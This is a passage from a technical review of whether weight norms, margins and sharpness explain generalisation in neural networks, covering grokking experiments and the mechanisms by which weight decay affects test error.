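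The correlation can hold across different architectures. For 88 networks trained on two datasets, using the three normalised convolutional architectures in the table, ranking by weight norm got 15.9% of pairs wrong and the R² was 0.80. When Cheng and colleagues added the versions without normalisation, these figures changed to 46.3% and 0.01.

The product of spectral norms did worse, even with an adjustment for depth. Within the four groups of CIFAR-10 networks trained with SGD, it was wrong for 40% to 51% of pairs. Jiang and colleagues had found a strongly negative correlation for this product, but depth varied in their survey. With a fixed architecture, the product hardly correlates with the gap in loss.

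### Combining the norm with sharpness

Cheng and colleagues mainly aimed to test whether norms predict generalisation better when combined with sharpness, which is how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. Neyshabur and colleagues had proposed this combination in 2017, based on bounds that contain both quantities. But when Jiang and colleagues combined them in a single formula, removing the norm made little difference to the correlation.

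Cheng and colleagues avoid choosing a formula. They consider only pairs in which one network has both the lower sharpness and the lower complexity, where complexity can be any of several norms. That network should have the smaller gap, and the pair is contradictory if it doesn't:

contradiction rate = (contradictory pairs) / (pairs in which one network is lower on both).

For normalised ResNet-18 networks trained with SGD, the weight norm and sharpness together had a contradiction rate of 3.0% and an R² of 0.98. Sharpness was measured here with fairly large random changes, typically half the size of each weight. Alone, the norm was wrong for 14.0% of pairs and sharpness for 13.3%. But the contradiction rate excludes pairs on which the two disagree, which are the difficult ones. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 2.4% of the remaining pairs, close to the observed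 rate. The two measures do seem to provide different information, but the low rate doesn't mean that they can rank every pair.

The combination of sharpness and weight norm failed when Cheng and colleagues pooled ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks with and without normalisation. They measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, adjusted for the weights' sizes. The trace adds up the curvature of the loss along each weight. The contradiction rate was 65.6% with the weight norm and 4.1% with a norm of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images.

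Much of the difference comes from the trace, which by itself was wrong for 68.9% of pairs. The weight norm alone was wrong for 39.4%, slightly better than guessing, and the output norm for 12.0%. When sharpness was measured with larger changes to the weights, the contradiction rates fell to 29.9% and 2.1%.

Measuring the gap in loss favours the output norm, because larger outputs raise the loss on misclassified images. The norm could therefore predict the gap well even if all the networks made the same number of mistakes. Cheng and colleagues don't report a gap in error, so we can't tell from their results how much of the norm's predictive success comes from the networks' confidence.

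No combination of measures worked well in every setting. For WideResNet without normalisation, even the best pair had a contradiction rate of 27.7%. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026) tested another measure in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*. It combines the curvature of the loss with the noise in its gradients. Across more than 5,000 networks, it tracked the gap in loss only under conditions close to those in which training barely moves the weights.

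### Corrupted test images

All these surveys tested networks on images of the same kind as the training images. Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, 2026) trained three types of convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted or slightly perturbed versions of the test images. They measured how far accuracy on these altered images fell below accuracy on the training images and, separately, on the ordinary test images.

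A measure that predicted the gap on ordinary test images did not reliably predict the gap on altered ones. Several measures based on sharpness and on input gradients were among the best at picking a network with a small gap. Input gradients describe how much the loss changes when an image changes slightly. Nakai and colleagues also tested norms and margins but don't list them among the leading measures. The differences between families of measures were small and depended on the architecture.

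A small gap is not always good, either. A network with 100% accuracy on the training images and 75% on corrupted ones has a gap of 25 points, while one with 80% and 60% has a gap of only 20 points but is worse on both. In their main comparison, Nakai and colleagues reduce this problem by including only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01.

The success of input gradients is relevant to norms because the product of spectral norms caps how strongly the output can react to the input. Jiang and colleagues measured both in their CIFAR-10 networks. Averaged over five runs, the size of the input gradient correlated at 0.38 with the gap in error over all pairs, and the correlation was positive for every hyperparameter. For the product of spectral norms, the correlation was −0.56. A network's actual sensitivity near the data therefore predicted the gap much better than the upper limit set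 by its norms.

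## Whether changing the norm changes test error

Surveys of trained networks can't show that the norm affects test error, because a setting such as the learning rate can change both. To test this, researchers have to set the norm or the margin themselves and see whether test error changes.

### A recipe for choosing the margin

Farhang, Bernstein and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin*, fixed the norm and the margin of ReLU networks in three steps. First they rescaled every input to the same length, √d₀, where d₀ is the number of input values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so its length became 28. Then they chose a target margin α_i for each training example and minimised

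Σ (f(x_i) − α_i y_i)².

If this loss reaches zero, example i has a margin of exactly α_i. With more than two classes, y_i is a list with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the margin is again α_i. After every training step, they rescaled each layer to a fixed Frobenius norm of √d_k, where d_k is the number of neurons in the layer.

The normalised margin measures each layer's norm relative to √d_k and each input's norm relative to √d₀. The recipe fixes the norms at these values, so the normalised margin equals the chosen target.

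### Large margins with chance accuracy

Bartlett and colleagues had found larger normalised margins in networks trained on true labels than in networks trained on random ones. Farhang and colleagues reproduced this with five-layer networks, each trained on 1,000 MNIST images, then reversed it by using the recipe to give the true-label network a target margin of 1 and the random-label network a target of 100. The recipe fixes Frobenius norms, which limit the spectral norms only loosely, but the target of 100 was large enough to give the random-label network larger margins even after division by Bartlett and colleagues' spectral complexity. The random-label network's test accuracy was 10%, compared with 81% for the true-label network.

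This result is consistent with the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues, although Farhang and colleagues present it as counter to the theory. The random-label network has a test error of 90%, so its bound must be at least 0.9, barring a very unlucky sample. The true-label network has smaller normalised margins and therefore a larger bound, which gives no useful guarantee. The experiment does rule out using these margins to predict which of two networks will have the lower test error, at least when the networks have learned different labels.

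### Twin networks

Farhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training pairs of two-layer networks on the same 500 correctly labelled MNIST images, with the same target margin and fixed norms. One network in each pair also had to fit an "attack set" of 1,000 randomly labelled images. In the pair they describe, the margins on the 500 shared images were nearly the same, but test accuracy was 81% without the attack set and 35% with it.

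Neyshabur and colleagues had done something similar with their confusion sets, and found that the norm and the test error rose together. In the twin experiment, wrong labels still greatly increase test error, even though the norm can't rise and the margins stay the same.

The twins also limit how tight a uniform convergence bound can be. Such a bound must hold for every function with a given norm and margin, however someone found that function. One twin has a test error of 65%, so a bound that depends only on the norms, the margins and the 500 examples can't be much below 65% for the other twin, whose test error is 19%.

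Farhang and colleagues also made a second set of twin networks, which differed only in how they were found. They drew random weights, with fixed layer norms, until a seven-layer network correctly classified five MNIST images of the digits 0 and 1. They then trained another network to reproduce the first one's outputs on those images, so that the margins matched to within 0.006%. They made 1,000 pairs for each of several widths. At some widths the sampled and trained networks had clearly different average accuracy, and the same happened with other pairs of digits and with CIFAR-10 images of dogs and ships. Peleg and Hein had found larger margins in networks trained by SGD than in networks found by guessing. Margins can't be the only difference between the two methods, since a gap in accuracy remains when the margins match. But five training images are very few, and the gap may be smaller in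 realistic problems.

### Where the margin does predict test accuracy

Without attack sets or random labels, the results were much better for the norm-based view. Farhang and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 1,000 correctly labelled MNIST images in three ways:

- They varied the size of the initial weights and kept the target margin at 1.
- They varied the target margin and left the norms free.
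- They varied the target margin and fixed the norms with the full recipe.

In all three experiments, test accuracy rose with the normalised margin, which is the target margin divided by the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. The three plots of accuracy against normalised margin fell on nearly the same curve.

Two of the three experiments have to agree for a reason that the paper doesn't give. Suppose we multiply all the initial weights of a two-layer network by c, and write the weights at any later time as cV. The output is then c² f(V; x), and with a target margin of 1 the loss is

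Σ (c² f(V; x_i) − y_i)² = c⁴ Σ (f(V; x_i) − y_i/c²)².

With very small steps, a network whose initial weights are multiplied by c follows the same path as one that starts from ordinary weights with a target margin of 1/c², though at a different speed. Tripling the initial weights is therefore the same experiment as reducing the target to a ninth. The third experiment provides the independent evidence because the researchers also held the norms fixed during training.

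### The Gaussian-process account

Farhang and colleagues suggest that a larger margin helps because it reduces noise in the predictions. Their model is a Gaussian process, a random function whose values at any set of inputs follow a joint normal distribution. The output of a network with random weights approaches a Gaussian process as its layers get wider.

Let σ set the typical size of the weights in each of K layers. Now keep only the random functions whose outputs on the training set equal γ times the labels. At a new input, the outputs of these functions are normally distributed with

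mean γC₁ and variance σ^(2K) C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ depend on the training data and the new input, but not on γ or σ. The ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is therefore γ/σ^K times a constant. Farhang and colleagues interpret γ/σ^K as the normalised margin.

Suppose C₁ = 0.5 and C₂ = 1 for some test image. With a normalised margin of 0.1, a randomly drawn function agrees with the average function about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. With a margin of 1 it agrees 69% of the time, and with a margin of 10 it almost always agrees.

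Averaging the outputs of m independent functions divides the variance by m. In this model, the average of 100 functions with a margin of 0.1 is therefore exactly as good as one function with a margin of 1. To test this, Farhang and colleagues trained many five-layer networks to tell odd digits from even, with target margins from 0.001 to 10. Averaging small-margin networks raised test accuracy to the level of a single large-margin network, and the curves looked very similar to those of the Gaussian process.

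The model also explains the counterexamples. A larger margin brings a function closer to the average function but doesn't improve the average. With random labels the average is useless, so a margin of 100 gives precise but wrong predictions. With an attack set, training finds a function that would be very rare among random functions that fit the 500 correct labels. However, the model treats a trained network as a random draw, which the sampled and trained twins show is not exactly right for networks of finite width.

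### How large initial weights lead to memorisation

In *Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization*, Mehta, Cutkosky and Neyshabur (2020) changed only the size of the initial weights in the first layer of a two-layer network. They used no weight decay or other explicit regularisation, and every network fitted all its training data. With sine activations, test accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN fell from a reasonable level to chance as the initial weights grew. With ReLU, accuracy also fell, but it levelled off well above chance.

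The sine case has a simple explanation. If the initial weights have standard deviation σ, the expected similarity between the hidden layer's responses to two inputs x and x′, per neuron, is at most

exp(−σ² ‖x − x′‖²/2).

For two images at distance 1, this limit is 0.61 when σ = 1 but 0.000004 when σ = 5. With large weights, the network therefore treats all images as unrelated. Training it to label one picture as a cat barely changes its response to another picture of a cat, so it can only memorise.

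Mehta and colleagues measure this with gradient alignment. They take the average inner product between the gradients of two training examples from the same class and divide it by the square of the average gradient length. Alignment is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. When Mehta and colleagues increased the initial weights, alignment and test accuracy both fell.

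Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so they trace the effect in ReLU networks to the loss. Suppose there are ten classes and the outputs start close to zero. The network gives each class a probability of about 0.1, so the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the scores is about −0.9 for the correct class and 0.1 for each of the others. This gradient is nearly the same for every picture of a cat. If the outputs start out very large, the gradient is almost zero for pictures that the network happens to classify correctly. For a misclassified cat, it is about −1 for "cat" and +1 for whichever wrong class has the highest score, so different cat pictures can change the weights in different directions.

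If this is right, one can undo the effect without making the weights smaller. Mehta and colleagues suggest dividing the scores by a larger constant before computing cross-entropy or, for squared loss, enlarging the targets along with the network. Enlarging the targets amounts to raising the target margin, as Farhang and colleagues did. Large initial weights would then be harmful only when they are large relative to the outputs needed for a low loss. This mechanism may also have contributed to Liao and colleagues' results from varying the initial weights.

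### Grokking

The experiments so far compare networks after training. Grokking lets researchers watch the norm and the test error change within a single run. In grokking, a network fits its training set early, does badly on the test set for a long time, and then improves sharply on it. Power and colleagues first reported this in 2022 on small arithmetic problems such as modular addition, where the network has to learn (a + b) mod p from some of the p² possible pairs. With p = 113, for example, 100 + 20 gives 7.

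Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, explain the delay in grokking by the weight norm. They trained networks with the norm held at a chosen value by rescaling the weights after every step. The final training loss formed an L-shaped curve when plotted against the norm, high at small norms and close to zero above a critical norm. The final test loss formed a U-shaped curve, with its lowest point near the same critical norm. They describe the U shape as common but not universal.

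A network that starts with a norm well above the critical value can fit the training data without moving far, and ends up where test loss is high. Weight decay then shrinks the norm exponentially. If the initial norm is w₀, the critical norm is w_c and the strength of weight decay is λ, the network reaches the critical norm after a time of about

ln(w₀/w_c) / λ.

Making weight decay ten times weaker should therefore make the delay ten times longer. Liu and colleagues tested this with a small network that learned to imitate another one from 100 examples. When they doubled the usual initial weights, the network never did well on new data without weight decay. It did well after a long delay with weak decay, and quickly with strong decay. The delay was inversely proportional to the strength of the decay, as predicted. When they halved the initial weights, the network did well quickly in every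 case.

They also produced grokking in ordinary tasks. When they trained a network on 1,000 MNIST images instead of 60,000, with much larger initial weights than usual, test accuracy rose long after the network had fitted the training set. The effect was weaker with film reviews. When they trained a network to predict a molecular property, test loss dropped sharply. They used no weight decay in the molecule experiment, so some implicit regularisation must have been at work.

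The reverse experiment removed grokking from modular addition by starting a transformer at 0.8 times its usual norm and holding it there throughout training. Training and test accuracy then rose almost together. This is good evidence that a large norm contributes to the delay in test accuracy. It also shows that a network can do well on new data without its norm falling during training, if the norm starts small enough.

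### Sliding along the solutions that fit

Weight decay can improve a network that already fits its training data. *The Geometry of Grokking* (Musat, 2025) illustrates this with a linear model, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, that has to learn addition from a single example, 1 + 1 = 2. The weights start at (−1, 1). Gradient descent changes both equally and soon brings them close to (0, 2), which fits the example but gives the wrong answer for most other sums. Every point on the line w₁ + w₂ = 2 fits the example equally well, so the training loss is the same all along it. Weight decay slowly moves the weights along this line to (1, 1), which has the smallest norm on the line and adds any two numbers correctly.

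With a penalty of λ‖w‖², the difference between the two weights shrinks as e^(−2λt), and the average squared error on random inputs shrinks as 2e^(−4λt), apart from a tiny error that the penalty causes. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes about 115 units of time when λ = 0.01 and about 6 when λ = 0.2. Earlier examples showed that gradient descent alone never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the training inputs, but weight decay removes it.

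Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* that something similar happens in non-linear models when weight decay is very weak. Training then has two phases. The weights first move almost exactly as they would without weight decay, until they reach a set of solutions that fit the data. After a time of about 1/λ, they begin to move along this set in the direction that reduces the norm fastest. Musat proves a closely related result and explains why the loss doesn't interfere with this second phase. Close to the set, the gradient of the loss is almost perpendicular to it, so the gradient can only hold the weights near the set.

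The theorem of Boursier and colleagues requires a smooth model and weights that would stay bounded during training without weight decay. This excludes ReLU networks, which are not smooth, and classifiers that fit all their data under cross-entropy, because their weights grow without bound. Training also may not reach the solution with the smallest norm, because the weights can stop at a stationary point.

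A more basic limitation is that a smaller norm need not mean a lower test error. Boursier and colleagues say this too. Suppose the true rule in the addition example were y = 2x₂ instead of y = x₁ + x₂. The training example would be the same, and gradient descent would reach the correct weights, (0, 2), almost at once. Weight decay would then move the weights to (1, 1), raising the average squared error from about 0 to about 2.

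Boursier and colleagues tested problems where solutions with a small norm are likely to predict well. They filled in a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3 from half its entries, modelling it as a product of factors. The product soon fitted the known entries, but it had many large singular values and predicted the missing entries badly. Much later, all but three of the singular values shrank towards zero, and the norm and the test loss both fell. Low norm and low rank coincide here, so we can't tell from this experiment which of them improves the predictions.

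### Grokking while the norm grows

*Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports on 20 runs with weight decay, 14 of which had a real delay between fitting the training data and generalising. In all 14, the norm was lower when the network generalised than when it had first fitted the training data, typically by more than half. But weight decay itself makes the norm fall, so such runs can't show whether the fall is essential to generalisation.

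Without weight decay, a network can grok while its weight norm rises. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, observed this in a two-layer network trained on modular addition with plain gradient descent. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) found the same with Adam on modular addition and subtraction. According to Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Golechha (2024) also saw it on more realistic tasks, MNIST and film reviews, and concluded that the norm is only correlated with generalisation. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that Golechha proposed other signs of generalisation, including a sharp fall in the entropy of the weights' absolute values.

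Kumar and colleagues explain grokking by a delay in learning features. Early in training, the weights may barely move, so the network behaves like a linear model with fixed features, as very wide networks do. This is called lazy training. If the fixed features suit the task badly, the network can fit the training set but fails on new data. Later the weights move far enough to change the features, and test error falls. In one of their examples, the target is a quadratic function but the initial features are mostly linear. The network first fits a linear function, which raises the test loss, and only later aligns its weights with the direction the target depends on.

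Large initial weights make training lazy, but so does multiplying the network's output by a large constant, because a tiny change in the weights is then enough to fit the labels. Kumar and colleagues used this constant to vary laziness without changing the initial norm. They repeated the MNIST experiment of Liu and colleagues with the same large initial weights, and grokking gradually disappeared as they made the constant smaller. Reducing the constant had the same effect in a transformer trained on modular addition.

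These experiments show that the initial norm alone isn't the cause, but they don't rule out the normalised margin as the cause. Under squared loss, multiplying the output by 100 with the target kept at 1 is much the same as reducing the target to 0.01 with the output unchanged. That again reduces the normalised margin, so both explanations predict worse test performance.

Another experiment favours the feature-learning account more clearly. Kumar and colleagues kept the network and its output scale the same and changed only the labels, so the scale of the weights can't explain the differences in their results. Test loss fell straight away when the labels matched the strongest of the network's initial features. The network grokked when they matched the 70th strongest, and never generalised from the data available when they matched the 100th.

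Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking can't occur in regression without weight decay, which seems to contradict the quadratic example. The two are compatible if the network hasn't fitted its training data exactly. At zero training loss the gradient is zero, so without weight decay the weights stop changing. Kumar and colleagues describe the early fit as imperfect, so a small training error may still be changing the features.

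### Rounding errors

Weight decay may also help by preventing a rounding problem. With cross-entropy, a network that fits its training data keeps raising its scores, and eventually the computer rounds the loss to zero. If the correct class leads the others by 17, the loss is the logarithm of 1 plus some numbers no larger than e^(−17), or about 0.00000004. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, adding a number this small to 1 gives exactly 1, so the loss becomes zero and the example can stop contributing to training. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) credits Prieto and colleagues with naming this problem softmax collapse.

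*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) reports that preventing the collapse lets networks grok on the usual arithmetic tasks. One method is to compute the probabilities with 64-bit numbers, which in our example raises the limit on the lead from about 17 to about 37. Another is to replace the exponential with a function that grows more slowly, and networks then grokked without any regularisation. On this account, weight decay can help by keeping the scores small enough for training to continue, and the falling norm is a side effect.

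The cause may differ between tasks. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2026) studied MNIST with cross-entropy, using only 200 images and initial weights 100 times the usual size. It attributes the late improvement entirely to the falling norm, but adds that a falling norm is not necessary in every case.

### Holding the norm fixed during grokking

Some researchers have proposed that networks grok when the norm falls to a particular threshold. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found similar norms at the moment of grokking in five networks of the same width, even though some took much longer to grok. However, *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) calls the causal relationship unclear.

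Truong and colleagues tested this by changing the norm directly. They first trained two-layer networks on modular addition with p = 59 and recorded the norm at which the networks grokked, about 55. They then repeated the runs from the same initial weights, but held the norm at a multiple of that value once the networks had fitted the training data. They did the same with a small transformer without normalisation layers. The table shows the median number of steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

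| Norm, relative to its natural value at grokking | Two-layer network | Transformer without normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1,492 | 718 |
| 1.00 | 4,077 | 6,608 |
| 1.15 | 13,426 | 73,966 |
| 1.20 | – | 99,920 |
| 1.30 | 27,925 | – |

The networks grokked at every norm in the table, so there is no threshold they have to cross, but grokking took much longer at larger norms. For the two-layer network, each 10% increase in norm roughly doubled the time to grok, up to about 1.25 times the natural norm, after which the time grew more slowly. An eightfold increase in the learning rate shortened the time by a factor of only 1.7 to 3.2. At a norm of 1.30, grokking took more than 20,000 steps, so a run stopped at that point would have wrongly suggested that this norm prevents grokking.

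The norm had to stay high to have this effect. When Truong and colleagues rescaled the weights only once and then continued training, the norm drifted back and the time to grok changed by no more than about 15%. Repeatedly rescaling the weights to their natural norm caused no delay, so the rescaling itself did not explain the delay at higher norms. A norm can also be too small. With p = 31, networks held at 0.85 times the natural norm did not grok in the time available.

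The effect depended on the architecture and the task. In a transformer with layer normalisation, holding the norm of any one group of weights above its natural value delayed grokking by at most a factor of two. Layer normalisation removes most of the connection between the size of the weights and the size of the outputs, so the delay in the other networks probably comes from the size of the outputs. This fits the experiments of Kumar and colleagues, who changed the output scale directly. In sparse parity, a task where the network has to find which few of its inputs determine the label, holding the norm high had the same effect as weaker weight decay and didn't produce the extra delay seen in modular addition.

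### Necessary, sufficient or neither

A large normalised margin is not sufficient for low test error, since the network trained with the attack set had the same margins as its twin but misclassified 65% of the test images. It is not strictly necessary either, because the average of many small-margin networks can match the test error of a single large-margin one. Farhang and colleagues argue that any complete explanation of ordinary training may still have to include the margin. Their single curve supports this, but the amount of feature learning changes along the same curve and could be the actual cause.

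Grokking doesn't require a falling norm either, because networks can grok while their norm rises or stays constant. A falling norm isn't sufficient, since Liu and colleagues found that below a critical amount of training data a network never generalises, however long weight decay is applied. The norm also doesn't determine the speed of grokking by itself. Truong and colleagues cite work by Minegishi and others in which a sparse network generalised faster than a dense one with the same norm. Truong and colleagues' own intervention shows that holding the norm higher delays generalisation in networks without normalisation layers that learn modular addition, by a factor of about 19 across the range tested for the two-layer network.

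## Whether weight decay works by making weights smaller

Weight decay shrinks the weights and usually lowers test error. In linear models, the smaller weights cause the lower error. In most modern networks, decay also changes the course of training, and several experiments suggest that this change affects test error more than the final size of the weights does.

### The classical case

Krogh and Hertz (1991) gave the standard explanation in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*. They studied a linear network that learns from the outputs of a "teacher" network of the same form, with the penalty ½λ‖w‖² added to the squared error. One can choose perpendicular directions in weight space that evolve independently. Let u be the teacher's weight in one of these directions, v the network's remaining error there, and A the amount by which the training inputs vary along it. Then

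dv/dt = −(A + λ)v + λu.

If A is zero, the data contain no information about that direction, and decay shrinks the network's weight there to zero as e^(−λt).

Decay also limits how much noise the network fits. If the labels contain noise with variance s², the expected squared error in each direction after training is

(λ²u² + s²A) / (λ + A)².

The error is smallest when λ = s²/u², whatever the value of A. With u = 1 and s² = 0.2, the best λ is 0.2. In a direction that the data barely cover (A = 0.1), this penalty reduces the error from 2 to 0.67. In a well-covered direction (A = 10), it makes almost no difference.

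For non-linear networks, Krogh and Hertz argue that a small decay moves the network to the smallest-norm point in whichever valley of solutions training reaches, much as in the later theories of grokking, but they admit they can't prove this point is the best one. They tested decay on NetTalk, where a network learns to pronounce English words. Their network had about 8,400 weights and trained on up to 5,000 words. Decay clearly reduced the squared error on new words, but the share of wrong sounds fell by less.

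*How Neural Networks Learn the Support is an Implicit Regularization Effect* (2024) proves a similar result for networks with hidden layers. When some input components are irrelevant to the task, weight decay shrinks the first-layer weights attached to them to zero exponentially. For ReLU networks, the proof requires SGD with one example at a time.

### Why the penalty favours few neurons

In a two-layer ReLU network, penalising squared weights has an effect that it lacks in a linear model. Take a hidden neuron with input weights w and output weight v. Multiplying w and the neuron's bias by c and dividing v by c leaves the function unchanged, but it changes the penalty:

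½(c²‖w‖² + v²/c²) ≥ |v| · ‖w‖.

As before, an average is never below the geometric mean, and the two sides are equal when c² = |v|/‖w‖, which makes the input and output weights equally large. A network that minimises the penalised loss must use this cheapest scaling for every neuron. If biases carry no penalty, penalising half the sum of squared weights therefore has the same solutions as penalising

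Σ |v_k| · ‖w_k‖.

*How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019) gives a formal proof of this idea, which it credits to earlier work by Neyshabur and others. If we scale every neuron so that ‖w_k‖ = 1, the penalty becomes the sum of the absolute values of the output weights. Statisticians use this penalty to make coefficients exactly zero.

Suppose a network can fit the data with one neuron whose |v| · ‖w‖ is 1, or with two neurons at 0.7 each. The penalty is lower for the single neuron, because the sum is 1 for that neuron and 1.4 for the pair. If the penalty added up the squares instead, it would be slightly lower for the pair, at 0.98.

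With one input, the penalty also adds up the changes in the function's slope, because each neuron bends the graph at one point and changes its slope there by |v| · |w|. The penalty is 1 for a graph that bends once, from slope 0 to slope 1, and 20 for one that switches ten times between slopes of 1 and −1. Parhi and Nowak (2023), in *Deep Learning Meets Sparse Regularization*, explain that there is always a best solution with fewer neurons than training examples, provided the network also has a direct linear connection from input to output. They extend the balance between input and output weights to deep networks, where the penalty again favours few active connections.

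For these networks, small weights do mean a simple function. But this result applies to the minimum of the penalised loss, which training may not reach. *PathProx* (2022) reports that gradient descent with weight decay seldom produces such sparse solutions.

In a small experiment, training kept simplifying a network after its neurons had nearly stopped changing size. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, started from large weights and trained 200 hidden neurons on four examples of a function that two neurons can compute. The training loss reached its minimum at epoch 447, while the neurons still pointed in many directions. The neurons' sizes had nearly settled by epoch 16,000, but their directions kept converging and formed tight groups by epoch 80,000. Neurons that point the same way act as one, so the network had become much simpler, and its test loss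 had fallen.

Much of this alignment happened after the weights had stopped shrinking. Xu and colleagues explain that decay prevents the network from fitting the data perfectly, and that the small remaining error keeps rotating the neurons. Without decay, the error would go to zero and the rotation would stop.

### Weight decay and low rank

The same algebra applies to two matrices multiplied without a ReLU between them. For a given product W_2W_1, the smallest possible value of ½(‖W_1‖² + ‖W_2‖²) is the product's nuclear norm. Penalising the squared norms of the factors therefore favours a low-rank product.

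Suppose the target matrix has singular values 5, 1 and 0.2, the loss is half the squared distance from it, and λ is 0.3. Penalising the squared entries of the matrix itself shrinks the singular values by the same proportion, to 3.85, 0.77 and 0.15. Penalising the squared entries of its two factors instead subtracts 0.3 from each singular value, stopping at zero, which gives 4.7, 0.7 and 0 and reduces the rank from three to two.

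*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay lowered the rank of the weight matrices further in trained networks, including transformers. Too much decay made the norm collapse. Moderate decay could improve performance, and networks with very strong decay still generalised at a much lower rank.

Lower rank may not be why decay helps, though. In *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019) changed the rank of trained image networks directly. A ResNet-18 had a test accuracy of 94.66% on CIFAR-10 after ordinary training, 94.44% after they lowered its rank and 93.66% after they raised it. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 73.08%, 72.57% and 72.67%. They conclude that rank plays little or no role in how well such networks perform. However, they changed the rank only during the last 15 epochs, so low rank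 could still matter earlier, while the network is learning its features.

### Penalising weights and shrinking weights

For plain gradient descent, adding ½λ‖w‖² to the loss is the same as shrinking the weights at each step, because the penalty's gradient is λw. The two differ for Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its typical recent size. If that gradient includes λw, Adam divides λw too, so a weight whose gradients are ten times as large as another's shrinks by a proportion only a tenth as large. Decoupled weight decay, the version in AdamW, shrinks every weight by the same proportion and applies Adam's rescaling only to the gradient of the loss.

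In *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) point out that decoupled decay roughly corresponds to penalising Σ c_i w_i², where c_i is the typical gradient size for weight i. So although it shrinks all weights by the same proportion, it does not minimise the ordinary weight norm. In their image experiments, decoupled decay gave better test accuracy than the plain penalty wherever the two differed.

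### The effective learning rate

Weight decay often helps most in networks where a normalisation layer cancels the scale of the weights before it. Shrinking those weights doesn't change the network's function, so on the classical account decay should do nothing. The rival explanation is that decay raises the effective learning rate.

Write the weights of such a layer as w = ρu, where ρ is their norm and u has norm 1. As before, the gradient is inversely proportional to the norm, so ∇L(w) = ∇L(u)/ρ. Without decay, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η gives

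w − η∇L(w) = ρ · [u − (η/ρ²) ∇L(u)].

The factor ρ in front does not affect the function. The bracket is an ordinary step for the direction u, with an effective learning rate of η/ρ² instead of η. Halving the norm quadruples this rate. Decay multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, which barely changes the effective rate of that step but lowers the norm for all later steps.

The gradient is perpendicular to the weights, because changing their scale doesn't change the loss. By Pythagoras, each step without decay therefore makes the weights longer, adding η²g²/ρ² to the squared norm, where g is the length of ∇L(u). The effective learning rate keeps falling. Decay removes about 2ηλρ² per step, and the two balance when

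ρ⁴ = ηg²/(2λ), so that η/ρ² = √(2ηλ)/g.

At a fixed learning rate, stronger weight decay makes the norm smaller and the effective learning rate higher. This could help explain why Cheng and colleagues found smaller generalisation gaps at smaller norms in networks with normalisation layers, even if the norm doesn't measure capacity. It can't be the whole explanation, because they also varied the learning rate, and raising it increases both the norm and the effective learning rate.

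### Recovering the benefit without decay

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, the effective learning rate in the first layer of a ResNet-32 fell by a factor of ten over the first 50 epochs. With decay, it stayed roughly constant between scheduled reductions of the learning rate.

They then applied decay to only some of the layers. Decay could limit the function only in the last layer, which had no normalisation after it. But decaying that layer made little difference, and most of the benefit came from decaying the layers where the scale of the weights had no effect on the output.

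In the main test, a network was trained without weight decay, and after every epoch each normalised layer was rescaled to the norm it had at the same epoch in a run with decay. This recovered almost all of the gain in test accuracy from decay, and adding decay to the last layer recovered the rest. Rescaling makes the weights smaller but also raises the effective learning rate, so the experiment alone can't separate the two effects. However, rescaling doesn't itself change the network's predictions, so it must help by affecting later training steps.

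This account doesn't cover networks without normalisation layers, where decay also helped. The table shows test accuracy on CIFAR-10 with SGD and no data augmentation.

| Network | Normalisation layers | Without decay | With decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | No | 83.20% | 84.87% |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 86.99% | 88.85% |
| ResNet-32 | No | 85.47% | 86.63% |
| ResNet-32 | Yes | 86.13% | 90.65% |

The gains were larger still with K-FAC, an optimiser that also estimates the curvature of the loss. With one version of K-FAC, weight decay raised the accuracy of the ResNet-32 without normalisation from 85.24% to 90.64%. In a linear network, decay under this optimiser amounts to penalising the output's sensitivity to the input, and Zhang and colleagues found that it greatly reduced this sensitivity in non-linear networks too. This finding is closer to the view that norms measure capacity. They also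 found that decay helps K-FAC by keeping the weights from growing so large that its curvature estimates have little effect.

### Pulling the weights towards a larger norm

If decay helps because small weights are better, a penalty that keeps the weights larger should do worse. Goldblum and colleagues tested this with a penalty they call norm-bias:

| ‖w‖² − μ² |.

It shrinks the weights when their norm is above μ and enlarges them when it is below. They first trained each network with weight decay, then set μ slightly above the norm it reached. The table gives average test accuracy on CIFAR-10 over ten runs.

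| Network | Normalisation layers | No penalty | Weight decay | Norm-bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 93.40% | 94.76% | 94.99% |
| DenseNet-40 | Yes | 90.78% | 92.26% | 92.46% |
| MobileNetV2 | Yes | 92.84% | 93.64% | 93.64% |
| ResNet-20 with Fixup | No | 10.00% | 91.42% | 91.55% |
| Four-layer fully connected | No | 58.88% | 58.95% | 59.13% |

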